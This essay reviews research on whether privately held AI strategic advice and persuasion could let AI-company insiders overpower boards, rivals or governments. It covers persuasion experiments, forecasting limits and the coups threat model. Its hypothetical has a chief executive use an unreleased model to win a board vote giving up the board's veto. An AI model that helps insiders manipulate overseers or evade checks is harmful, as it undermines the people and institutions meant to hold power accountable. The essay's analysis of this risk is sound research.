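# Private access to superhuman strategic advice and persuasion as a source of insider power

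## What is the concern, and what would have to be true?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems use them before anyone else can, and keep some of them to themselves. If such a system gives good advice on how to persuade people, what a rival will do next, or when to concede in a negotiation, the few people who control it have help that their opponents lack. Some researchers fear that this could let a small group prevail over competitors, the board meant to supervise it, or even a government. Others think the advantage would be slight, because skilled people already do some of these things about as well as possible.

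Suppose the board of an AI company will vote in three weeks on whether to give up its right to block the release of a new model. The chief executive wants the board to give up the right and can count on three of the seven directors. The chief executive and two deputies put the problem to a model that the company has not released, and give it the minutes of past meetings, the directors' speeches and years of correspondence. The model estimates how each director will vote, writes a separate briefing for each of the four doubters, suggests an order in which to meet them, and proposes a concession to offer if the count is still one short. The directors have the papers that management sends them, perhaps a lawyer, and whatever chatbot the public can buy. Executives have always prepared for votes, and a good chief of staff would do most of this anyway. The new element is that one side's adviser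 may be better than any the other side could hire.

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how often they take strategic advice from unreleased models. In a footnote to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander passes on a reviewer's suggestion that companies already make strategic decisions this way. This is hearsay, and Alexander says the reviewer had "minimal inside information".

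It is much better established that companies have stronger models than they release. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Today it is usually a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text and answers in text. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain why company staff have access to stronger frontier models than the public does. Staff use a new model for months before its public release. Some abilities, such as hacking and weapons research, are too dangerous to sell, and they expect companies to hold those back for a long time. Employees also work with "helpful-only" models, which have few of the safeguards that make a public chatbot refuse a request. Such a model would presumably answer if an executive asked it for a particular director's weak point.

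### The argument from exclusive access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how one person or a small group could seize a country, and name three things that would make this easier. AI systems that replace soldiers and civil servants could be openly loyal to one leader. AI systems could have a secret loyalty, built in by whoever trained them. Or a few people could have exclusive access to an AI system with abilities that help in taking power, such as weapons development, hacking, strategic planning and persuasion, while rivals, overseers and the public could not use it.

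According to the argument about access, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had equally strong AI, because other actors could keep it in check. On this view, the danger lies in the gap between the group's AI and everyone else's, and that gap is likely to grow in two places.

The gap in AI ability could grow between companies. Rising training costs leave fewer firms able to compete, and a government might combine their work into a single project. Once AI can do AI research, the first firm to reach that point may progress much faster than the rest. A delay of a few months before public release could then mean an enormous gap in ability between the AI that insiders use and the AI available to everyone else.

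Private access could also develop inside a company. At present, many employees can use the best models. As the models become more dangerous, the company will restrict them, but a chief executive can ask for unrestricted and unmonitored use by citing productivity or legal liability, and a head of state can ask for it by citing national security. If AI takes over the research itself, researchers will no longer need access. That leaves an insider group of the few executives, senior staff or officials who control access to a developer's strongest models. They might be able to hide what those models can do, since no rule required companies to disclose the abilities of models used only internally when the paper was written.

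The quantity of advice matters as well as its quality. A politician today has only a handful of good strategists. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a model that matches human experts, each thinking far faster than a person. It says a leader with that much labor could win elections by large majorities, spread targeted disinformation, form useful alliances, find legal loopholes, and dismantle checks and balances while keeping plausible deniability. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, a head of state does most of this in sequence. The claim is that one side would use familiar political methods much better, and use many more of them at once.

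In AXRP's August 2025 podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Daniel Filan asked Davidson how much exclusive access to powerful AI would matter on its own. Davidson thought that a leader who had such AI and could deny it to opponents might gain a big edge in political maneuvering, which in real cases involves years of back and forth. In Venezuela, for example, the eventual winner spent time in jail. But Davidson called it "a lot less clear" whether exclusive access alone could be enough for a coup. He said its most obvious use would be getting advice on how to bring about one of the other dangers, such as how to push AI that is loyal to the leader into the army. He added that a head of state would have to intervene heavily in AI development to get exclusive access, whereas an AI company has it by default.

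Davidson's doubt is about coups, and it applies only weakly to a board vote, a merger or a clause in a bill, where less is at stake and fewer people have to change their minds. An insider group that is nowhere near able to seize a state could still win contests of this size that it would otherwise have lost.

### Four different abilities

"Strategic advice" covers at least four abilities, and a model may have one without the others.

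Persuading means changing what people believe or do by telling them things. Forecasting means accurately estimating how likely events are, such as a bill passing or a rival suing. Negotiating means getting good terms from a party whose agreement one needs. This can involve persuasion, but a negotiator can also succeed without changing anyone's opinion, by finding out what the other side would accept and conceding things that matter less to their own side. Planning strategy means choosing a course of action over many steps while other people respond to it. In the board case, the briefings are persuasion, the vote count is a forecast, the concession is negotiation, and the order of the meetings is strategy.

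Persuasion and strategic planning also differ in how easily a model can learn them. Davidson told AXRP that he found it unsurprising that models had become persuasive, since their training data is full of conversations that show what persuades people and what does not. Planning is harder to learn from examples because an action's results emerge from a complicated social and political system much later, mixed up with the effects of everything else that happened. He guessed that models would become skilled at planning later than at coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer automatically.

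Strategic advice is also easier to keep secret than persuasion. Persuasion has to reach its target, who may notice it, keep the message and show it to a lawyer. An executive can use a forecast or a plan without sharing it with anyone. For example, if insiders used a better forecast to schedule a vote for March rather than May, the directors would see the date but not the forecast behind it.

### Better than whom?

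Most tests of AI compare a model with people working unaided. In a contest between an insider group and its opponents, the opponents have AI too, so the relevant comparison is between the insiders with their AI and the opponents with theirs. A chess program that no champion could beat gives a player no advantage over an opponent who uses the same program.

In a made-up example, a skilled advocate might move listeners by 8 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, the best public model by 12, and the private model by 13. Against a board whose advisers use the public model, the private model has a 1-point advantage, though the news would report its 5-point advantage over the human expert. The 1-point advantage is the private lead, meaning the gap in ability between the insiders' AI and the best AI their opponents can use. People often state this lead in months of progress. It can be small even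 when the models are superhuman, and large even when they are mediocre.

Equal access would not remove every concern, however. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers in typed conversation. The paper warns that power could go to whoever has the most capable system, or to the suppliers even when all users have the same system, since a supplier can decide which positions its models will argue for. For example, a director who asks the company's own public chatbot for help against management would be relying on a model whose positions management can decide. The paper adds that cheap and widely available persuasion could instead help small charities and activists against richer rivals. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, discussed both possibilities in his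 newsletter, Import AI (2026), and asked whether society wants the market alone to decide who gets such abilities.

For an insider group to gain power from private advice, then, four things have to be true at once:

1. The AI is better at the task than the best alternative. For a chief executive that is an excellent lawyer, a seasoned lobbyist and a public chatbot, all of which money already buys.
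2. The insiders have it, and their opponents have nothing close to it.
3. The decision is one that argument or foresight can change. If a founder holds most of the votes, or a director must follow an investor's instructions, there is nobody to persuade.
4. No check stops the result or undoes it later. Courts, shareholders, regulators, journalists and the next election all get a turn after the vote.

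The danger requires all four conditions, so a skeptic needs to refute only one. If each had a 50% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all four would be one in sixteen. I would not rely on that figure, because they are not independent. An adviser good enough to win the vote may also be good at finding the procedure that no court will review, and the Forethought paper includes legal loopholes in its list for this reason. To reduce exclusivity, the paper recommends that developers share general strategic abilities with the public or, where that is too risky, with many people inside the company, its auditors and both the executive and legislative branches of government.

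### The prediction that there is little to gain

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that the AI will be much better than people at two of these abilities. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The prediction applied particularly to teams of humans, and especially to teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They acknowledged that it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human failings, such as poor calibration in forecasters or limited patience in persuaders.

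Their reason is "irreducible error", the part of a forecast's error that comes from chance in the events themselves and that no amount of skill removes. The rest comes from the forecaster's ignorance, and they think trained people have already eliminated nearly all of it.

The usual measure of forecasts makes the idea exact. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that does not, so lower is better. If an event's true probability, given everything anyone could know, is *q*, and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is

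*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

Only the second term depends on the forecaster. For an event with a true probability of 70%, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21, and one who says 60% expects 0.22, so an AI could improve on the second forecaster's expected score by at most 0.01. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people are already near the lowest achievable error, exclusive access to a better forecaster is worth little too, because the private model and the public one are both close to that limit.

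The crux is how close human forecasters already are to the limit of what can be predicted. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the essay, calls the prediction baseless. Its example is protein structures, where human methods stalled at around 40% accuracy and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%, so the limit was a human one. This is a fair reason not to treat every plateau as a law of nature, but a protein has a definite structure to find, while an election six months away may not yet have a definite winner. A more relevant argument appears on Astral Codex Ten. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models of sports and film revenues by only 3 to 6%, suspects that little room for improvement remains. Alexander answers that sports leagues deliberately make games hard to predict, and that professional forecasters have already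 removed about three times as much uncertainty from mostly geopolitical questions as the sports figures suggest is possible. He gives odds of about 70 to 30 that AI will far surpass the best people.

The record so far does not show whether AI systems can forecast better than the best people. By July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. We would expect to see parity whether people are already near the limit of possible accuracy or AI systems are on their way to surpassing them.

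I doubt that the argument from chance applies well to a boardroom. An election depends on millions of people and on events that have not happened yet. Three weeks before a board vote, the seven directors have mostly formed their views. The chief executive is uncertain largely because he or she doesn't know those views, and better analysis can reduce that uncertainty.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue more broadly that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who work with its help. Whatever its merits against fears of runaway machines, this argument does not help the directors much, because both they and the executives work with AI and the executives have the stronger one.

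The persuasion half of the prediction is narrower than it may look. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor criticize experiments on AI persuasion for asking people to do things that involve little or no sacrifice, such as stating a belief or giving a £20 bonus to charity. The same criticism applies to the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which measured policy opinions and donations out of a £1 bonus, so those results do not refute the prediction. But a director who votes to give up the board's veto usually loses nothing personally. The director is a fiduciary, legally obliged to act in the interest of others, and a bad vote harms those others. Even if AI is no better than a trained person at talking people into harming themselves, the chief executive could still use it to get the fourth vote.

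## How persuasive is AI compared with skilled people?

Persuasion is the easiest of the four abilities to test on large numbers of people. Since 2024, researchers have had tens of thousands of volunteers exchange typed messages with AI systems to measure how much their opinions change. Most of the volunteers discussed political questions with a stranger, which is different from a director listening to a chief executive, but the experiments are still the best evidence on how AI compares with people who persuade for a living.

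### How a persuasion experiment works

Participants first rate their agreement with a statement, such as a proposed government policy, from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each of them to talk with an AI instructed to persuade them, talk with a human persuader, or join a control group that chats about something neutral. Everyone then rates the statement again. The persuasive effect of the AI or the human persuaders is their group's average final rating minus the control group's, in percentage points.

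The control group accounts for changes in ratings that are unrelated to the arguments. If average agreement rises from 40 to 55 among people who talked with the AI, and from 40 to 42 in the control group, the persuasive effect is 15 minus 2, or 13 points. This effect is an average. The AI might have moved every participant by 13 points, or a quarter of them by 52 and the rest not at all. How the changes are distributed matters in a vote, because someone who moves from 20 to 33 probably still votes no.

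Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The first three used this design with ten British policy proposals. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and six exchanges, and participants did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine. For the AI persuaders, the researchers used models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI that the public could use, and told them to argue with facts and evidence.

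### The human opponents

Earlier studies mostly compared AI with ordinary people who had little reason to try hard. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a 2025 meta-analysis of seven such studies, which found AI and people about equally persuasive on average. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for stronger human opponents for AI and paid them to win.

| Persuaders | Who they were | Pay and preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
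|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 132 online workers | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 of the best from 1,154 entrants | £24 an hour, about £8 more per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, typically with some 10,000 past conversations | £140 an hour, the same prizes, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
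| Elite debaters | 56 semifinalists or better at major international contests, including 4 world champions | £30 an hour, about £8.50 more per conversation, the same prizes, 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 of the same debaters | As before, plus about 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters also chose the ten issues, picking the positions they expected to argue best. They still achieved only about two thirds of the AI's effect of roughly 13 points. No individual did better than the AI, and the highest of 318 separate estimates of individual human persuasiveness was 9.9 points, for a coached debater. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person, depending on the group. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller with participants who already knew the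 issue well.

These models' lead of about five points over the best available people is large for a 14-minute chat, but it is not a private lead, because anyone could have used the models.

### Why the AI had the advantage

To test whether the debaters had lost because they did not know what works in a typed conversation with a stranger, Hackenburg and colleagues brought 43 of them back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and reread their old conversations, each marked with how far it had moved the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, too little to distinguish from chance. By the researchers'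 calculation for this comparison, the AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. Conversations with the restricted AI had as many exchanges as those with the ordinary AI, so shorter conversations do not explain the loss. Because the researchers imposed both limits together, the experiment cannot separate the effect of writing less from the effect of writing slowly.

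Slowing the AI mostly reduced how much information it gave. Its claim density, the number of checkable factual claims made per conversation, fell from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by nearly 12 points. Their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well their partner had understood them fell by little more than half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

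That relationship uses a logarithmic scale, so each doubling counts the same:

effect = *a* + *b* × log₂(number of claims).

Doubling the number of claims adds *b* points, whether from 12 to 24 or from 24 to 48. If the pattern continues beyond the range the researchers tested, a model that already makes 37 claims in 15 minutes would need to make 74 to gain another *b* points. Each additional claim would then add less than the one before, and reading speed limits how many claims a person can take in.

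The study's design limits the claim-density explanation. The chat window blocked copying and pasting, so debaters could not paste in paragraphs they had prepared in advance. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this may have slowed the humans down. A person with time to prepare a written case might make up some of the difference.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports American experiments with 19,145 people, in which chatbots were told either simply to persuade or to rely on facts and evidence. The factual instruction brought no overall gain. It made models from Anthropic and xAI more persuasive but OpenAI's less so. GPT-5 raised the share of people on its side by about 20 percentage points with the plain instruction and 11 with the factual one. A model also rated the tactics used in 4,790 of the conversations.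 Heavier use of sources and numbers was not associated with larger changes of opinion, but calls to take concrete action were. These ratings measured how prominent a tactic was, not how many claims a chatbot made, and the tactics were not randomly assigned. Claim density is still a good explanation of how AI beat the debaters, but telling a model to use more facts does not reliably make it more persuasive.

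### What makes one model more persuasive than another

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study of what makes some models more persuasive than others, and so of where a private lead might come from. In the study, 19 language models tried to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The researchers varied the model's size, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the person.

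Bigger models persuaded better, but not by much. The study measures size by the amount of computation that goes into training. Each tenfold increase brought about 1.6 points, so the expected gain from a model with *k* times the computation is

1.59 × log₁₀(*k*) points.

A model a hundred times larger than the best of early 2025 would be about 3.2 points more persuasive. Among commercial models, which their developers had trained further in different ways, size made no reliable difference.

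Post-training, the additional training of a finished language model toward some purpose such as being helpful or persuasive, mattered more than computation. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were the same size but were post-trained differently. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, a slightly larger gain than the formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation.

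The researchers also post-trained models for persuasion. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no measurable effect. A second method, which worked better, used 56,283 conversations to train a separate model to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. The persuading model then wrote at least twelve candidate replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9. That matched the older GPT-4o, so this kind of persuasiveness may be hard to keep private. The same method added only about 0.6 points on average for the commercial models.

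Instructions were the next most important factor. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from the research literature did worse than the simple instruction, including moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's own values.

Personalization, or fitting a message to facts known about its recipient, added only 0.4 points. The researchers gave the model each person's starting opinion and written reasons for it, and in some versions also nine facts such as age, gender and party. No version added as much as a full point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found no clear benefit from tailoring messages with earlier models. A chief executive knows far more about a director than these models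 knew about the people they were trying to persuade, so the effect may not be as small in a boardroom.

In the *Science* study, a chat with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interaction, but their test was smaller and used older systems.

Chen and colleagues' November 2025 test of four leading models gives a rough idea of how much rival companies' best models can differ in persuasiveness at one time. On raising the federal minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the share of people on its side by 16.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 14.5, Gemini 3 by 13.6 and Grok 4 by 10.7. The best model was about 2 points ahead of the second and 6 ahead of the last. These figures count people on one side of the question, so they are not directly comparable with points on the 0 to 100 scale.

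The same researchers found that chatbots were more persuasive than real campaign advertising. The chatbots raised support by about 20 points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents, while a campaign-style video raised it by 13.5. But the video lasted under a minute and the chatbots typically wrote over 600 words, so part of their advantage may be that people spent longer with them.

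### The cost in accuracy

The changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and their colleagues checked 466,769 claims, mostly by having a fact-checking model search the web, and compared a sample of its verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. The fact-checking model rated 81% of all claims as accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, its accuracy was 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a model with all the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

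Making false claims does not seem to make a model more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. The UK government's AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that inaccuracy may instead arise because a model that keeps producing claims runs out of solid ones and turns to weaker material.

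Listeners' suspicion offers little protection against false claims. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had lied. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models raised belief substantially when they argued for a theory and lowered it when they argued against one, and people rated the models that promoted a theory as more informative. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

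Costello and colleagues also found that telling a model to give only accurate information greatly weakened its case for a conspiracy, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to make such a case. Both safeguards depend on whoever controls the model. An insider group with a helpful-only version would face no refusals and could leave out the accuracy instruction. Someone might still check its claims, and an opposing lawyer is more likely to do so than a paid survey participant.

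### From opinions to votes, donations and signatures

People are harder to persuade about presidential candidates than about policy proposals, on which many have no settled view. Before the 2024 American election, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump with more than 2,300 people, and published the results in *Nature* in 2025. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same journal (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), reports that a conversation moved support by 2 to 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The effect reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, about which fewer people had strong feelings. Even the smaller effect is larger than the average effect of political advertising. Accuracy suffered here too, and chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those arguing for left-leaning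 ones.

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured an action, giving money, rather than opinions. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The researchers had instructed the AI to explain what a donation would concretely achieve.

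*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, under their own name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

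In both experiments, there was almost no correlation between how much a version of the AI changed opinions and how many signatures it collected. Instructing the AI to supply information about the issue was among the most effective ways to change minds. It was the least effective of eight ways to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16 points. Combining all the methods raised signing by almost 24 points. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had disagreed, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed but had not yet acted.

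This weakens any inference from opinion studies to contests for power, because those depend on what people do. An AI that is good at getting sympathizers to turn up and vote could win a close contest without changing any opponent's mind. A director might think better of the chief executive's plan after a conversation and still vote against it.

### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked all their participants to answer the questions again. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people did so, a median of ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero, which left the AI 1.5 points ahead. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.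 The researchers had registered a plan in advance for the main experiments, but not for this follow-up.

More of the effect remains after shorter periods. In the 2025 *Science* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, and about a third remained after the same time in the study by Lin and colleagues. Together, the studies suggest that much of the effect fades within weeks and a small part lasts for most of a year.

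How much the decay matters depends on the decision. A persuader who needs a director's support for a single vote can talk to them the day before, and the director cannot take the vote back when the effect wears off. A group that needs lasting support, from a board that meets every quarter or a public that votes again, has to keep persuading them, and its opponents get the same opportunities to do so.

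### Outside a paid survey

Hackenburg and colleagues list several reasons why their results might not carry over to ordinary life. The participants were volunteers who received about £12 an hour to pay attention. The conversations were in text, which an AI can write much faster than a person, and humans might do better in speech or in person. The persuaders were strangers, so the study did not test advocates whom the listener already knew and trusted. The donations were small. The researchers add that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than debaters and canvassers.

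Attention may be the most serious of these limits. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 Americans used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's version quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end of the study.

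The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions are spread), and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on the proposal, the quiet method would have shifted about 1 percentage point of the vote and the open one about 21. The chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered it, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested questions to create openings. Brief mentions also had little effect when they did occur. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations even among the users they reached. Users also rated the chatbot as somewhat more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

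The small effect is good news, since a company might abuse its position by covertly steering the public through a popular chatbot. But Velez and colleagues point out that their test was restrained, because they changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade. They also note that an effect this small could still matter in a close election.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) argues that AI probably does not yet out-persuade professionals outside experiments. Linch adds that persuasion in practice includes building relationships and shaping what a whole group takes for granted, which a 14-minute chat hardly tests. Tadepalli argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them.

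These objections apply more to persuading the public than to persuading a few people who have to listen. Most users rarely talk to chatbots about politics, but a director cannot easily avoid a chief executive who wants to discuss next month's vote. That situation is closer to the open conversation in Velez and colleagues' study, which had a large effect, than to the eight weeks of passing remarks.

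### Persuading people against their own interest

Signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus requires too little sacrifice to test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about self-interest. The nearest test is an experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). Participants took a quiz of ten two-option questions and were paid for correct answers. A persuader, either a paid human or the older model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to talk them into the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Participants knew the advice might not be helpful.

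People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy fell by 7.8 percentage points when a human argued for the wrong answer, and by 15.1 when Claude did. Participants wanted the right answer and came to believe the wrong one, so they did not knowingly give anything up. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The quiz tested deception about facts, and although participants stood to lose money, the stakes were small. The human persuaders were ordinary online workers, whereas the prediction concerns trained people.

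At the start of the quiz, participants followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders' advice, but this lead shrank by about one point with each question. The decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After participants had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made no detectable difference.

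People therefore have some defense against being misled when they can check what they hear and will deal with the same adviser again. None of these experiments tested whether people could be talked into a large loss they could see coming.

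## Can AI persuade a particular director or official?

The chief executive in the board example needs one more vote, from any of four doubters. Experiments on thousands of strangers give an average effect, and an average says little about whether one of these four people will change sides. But the chief executive gets four attempts. If each doubter has a probability *p* of switching, and they decide independently, the chance of winning over at least one is

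1 − (1 − *p*)⁴.

That comes to about 19% if *p* is 5%, and 34% if it is 10%. An adviser who could raise each doubter's chance from 5% to 10% would therefore nearly double the chief executive's chance of winning the vote. This calculation simplifies by assuming that directors decide independently, when in fact they talk to one another. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) used field experiments to study how legislators use staff briefings, cues from others and group discussion to take positions, and a board has all of these too. A director who is persuaded might persuade a colleague, or one firm opponent might keep the others from changing their minds.

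Nobody has measured *p* for real directors, or how much a better AI would raise it. The available evidence is indirect.

### How a director differs from a survey participant

To be persuaded, a person has to receive a message and then accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) uses these two steps to analyze the risk to elections. A director can hardly avoid hearing from the chief executive, so nearly all the difficulty here is in getting the director to accept the message.

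Several things make directors and officials harder to persuade than survey participants. They often know the subject well, and the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who did. They may have held a position for years and defended it in public. They also have to account for their decisions to shareholders, voters or a court, while survey participants don't have to account for their answers. In most persuasion experiments, the participant talks to one persuader and nobody rebuts the argument, but a director can take the chief executive's argument to a lawyer, an investor or a colleague who opposes it.

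An existing relationship could help or hurt the persuader. A director who has trusted the chief executive for ten years may accept a claim without checking it, while one who has caught the chief executive exaggerating may check everything. Repeated contact gives the persuader more chances and lets an adviser learn from each failed attempt, but it could also make the target more wary. The quiz-takers whom Claude misled became less willing to follow its advice.

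### What personal information adds

The chief executive's most obvious asset is knowing the directors personally. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether an AI can use such knowledge. In the study, 900 people held ten-minute online debates, on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms, with either another participant or GPT-4, then already an older OpenAI model. Some opponents saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the debate proposition from 1 to 5 before and after.

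GPT-4 with the six facts was the most persuasive opponent. Compared with a human who didn't have the facts, it raised the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent by 81.2%. This means that when one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 in 64.4% of cases (1.812 ÷ 2.812). GPT-4 without the facts raised the odds by 21.9%, which could easily be chance. Seeing the facts did not detectably help human debaters.

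The experiment does not establish whether the personal facts made GPT-4 more persuasive. The original article concluded that they did, but its comparison of GPT-4 with and without the facts contained a calculation error. The *Author Correction* of September 2026 reports that the facts raised the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the true effect could be nothing or very large. The result for strongly held opinions is also uncertain. GPT-4's advantage over people was no longer statistically significant there, but the estimate was still 64.2%, so the experiment does not show that strong opinions protect anyone.

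Larger studies have ruled out big gains from this kind of information. The *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues found an average gain of 0.4 points, with an interval of 0.2 to 0.6. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit in a study that could have detected a difference of 2 points. Earlier results were more favorable to tailoring. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz and colleagues, 2024) found statistically significant effects for 20 of the 33 personalized messages it tested.

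One reason for the small gains may be that tailoring only helps if people differ in which argument persuades them, and if the persuader can tell who is who. Suppose argument A moves half the population by 14 points and the other half by 10, and argument B does the reverse. Either argument, used on everyone, moves people by 12 points on average. A persuader who always picks the right one gets 14. If age and party identify the right argument only 60% of the time, the average is

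0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 10 = 12.4,

a gain of 0.4 points. The numbers are invented, but they show how a small measured gain from survey facts is compatible with a larger one from better information. In a boardroom both conditions are more favorable to the persuader. One director may oppose the plan because of lawsuits and another because of safety, and years of correspondence would probably reveal which.

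Research on richer data has only begun. Jacob Teeny, a marketing professor who has reviewed the field with Sandra Matz, suggests in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) that demographic facts may be too broad to be useful, and that people's chatbot histories reveal their private thoughts. He also warns that messages can backfire if recipients find them invasive. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) describes a system that searches a person's old Reddit posts and predicts whether a given comment will change that person's view. The useful facts about a person varied from one post to the next, so a fixed profile was not enough. The system only predicts whether a comment will work, so an executive would still need to find an argument that does, and there may not be one.

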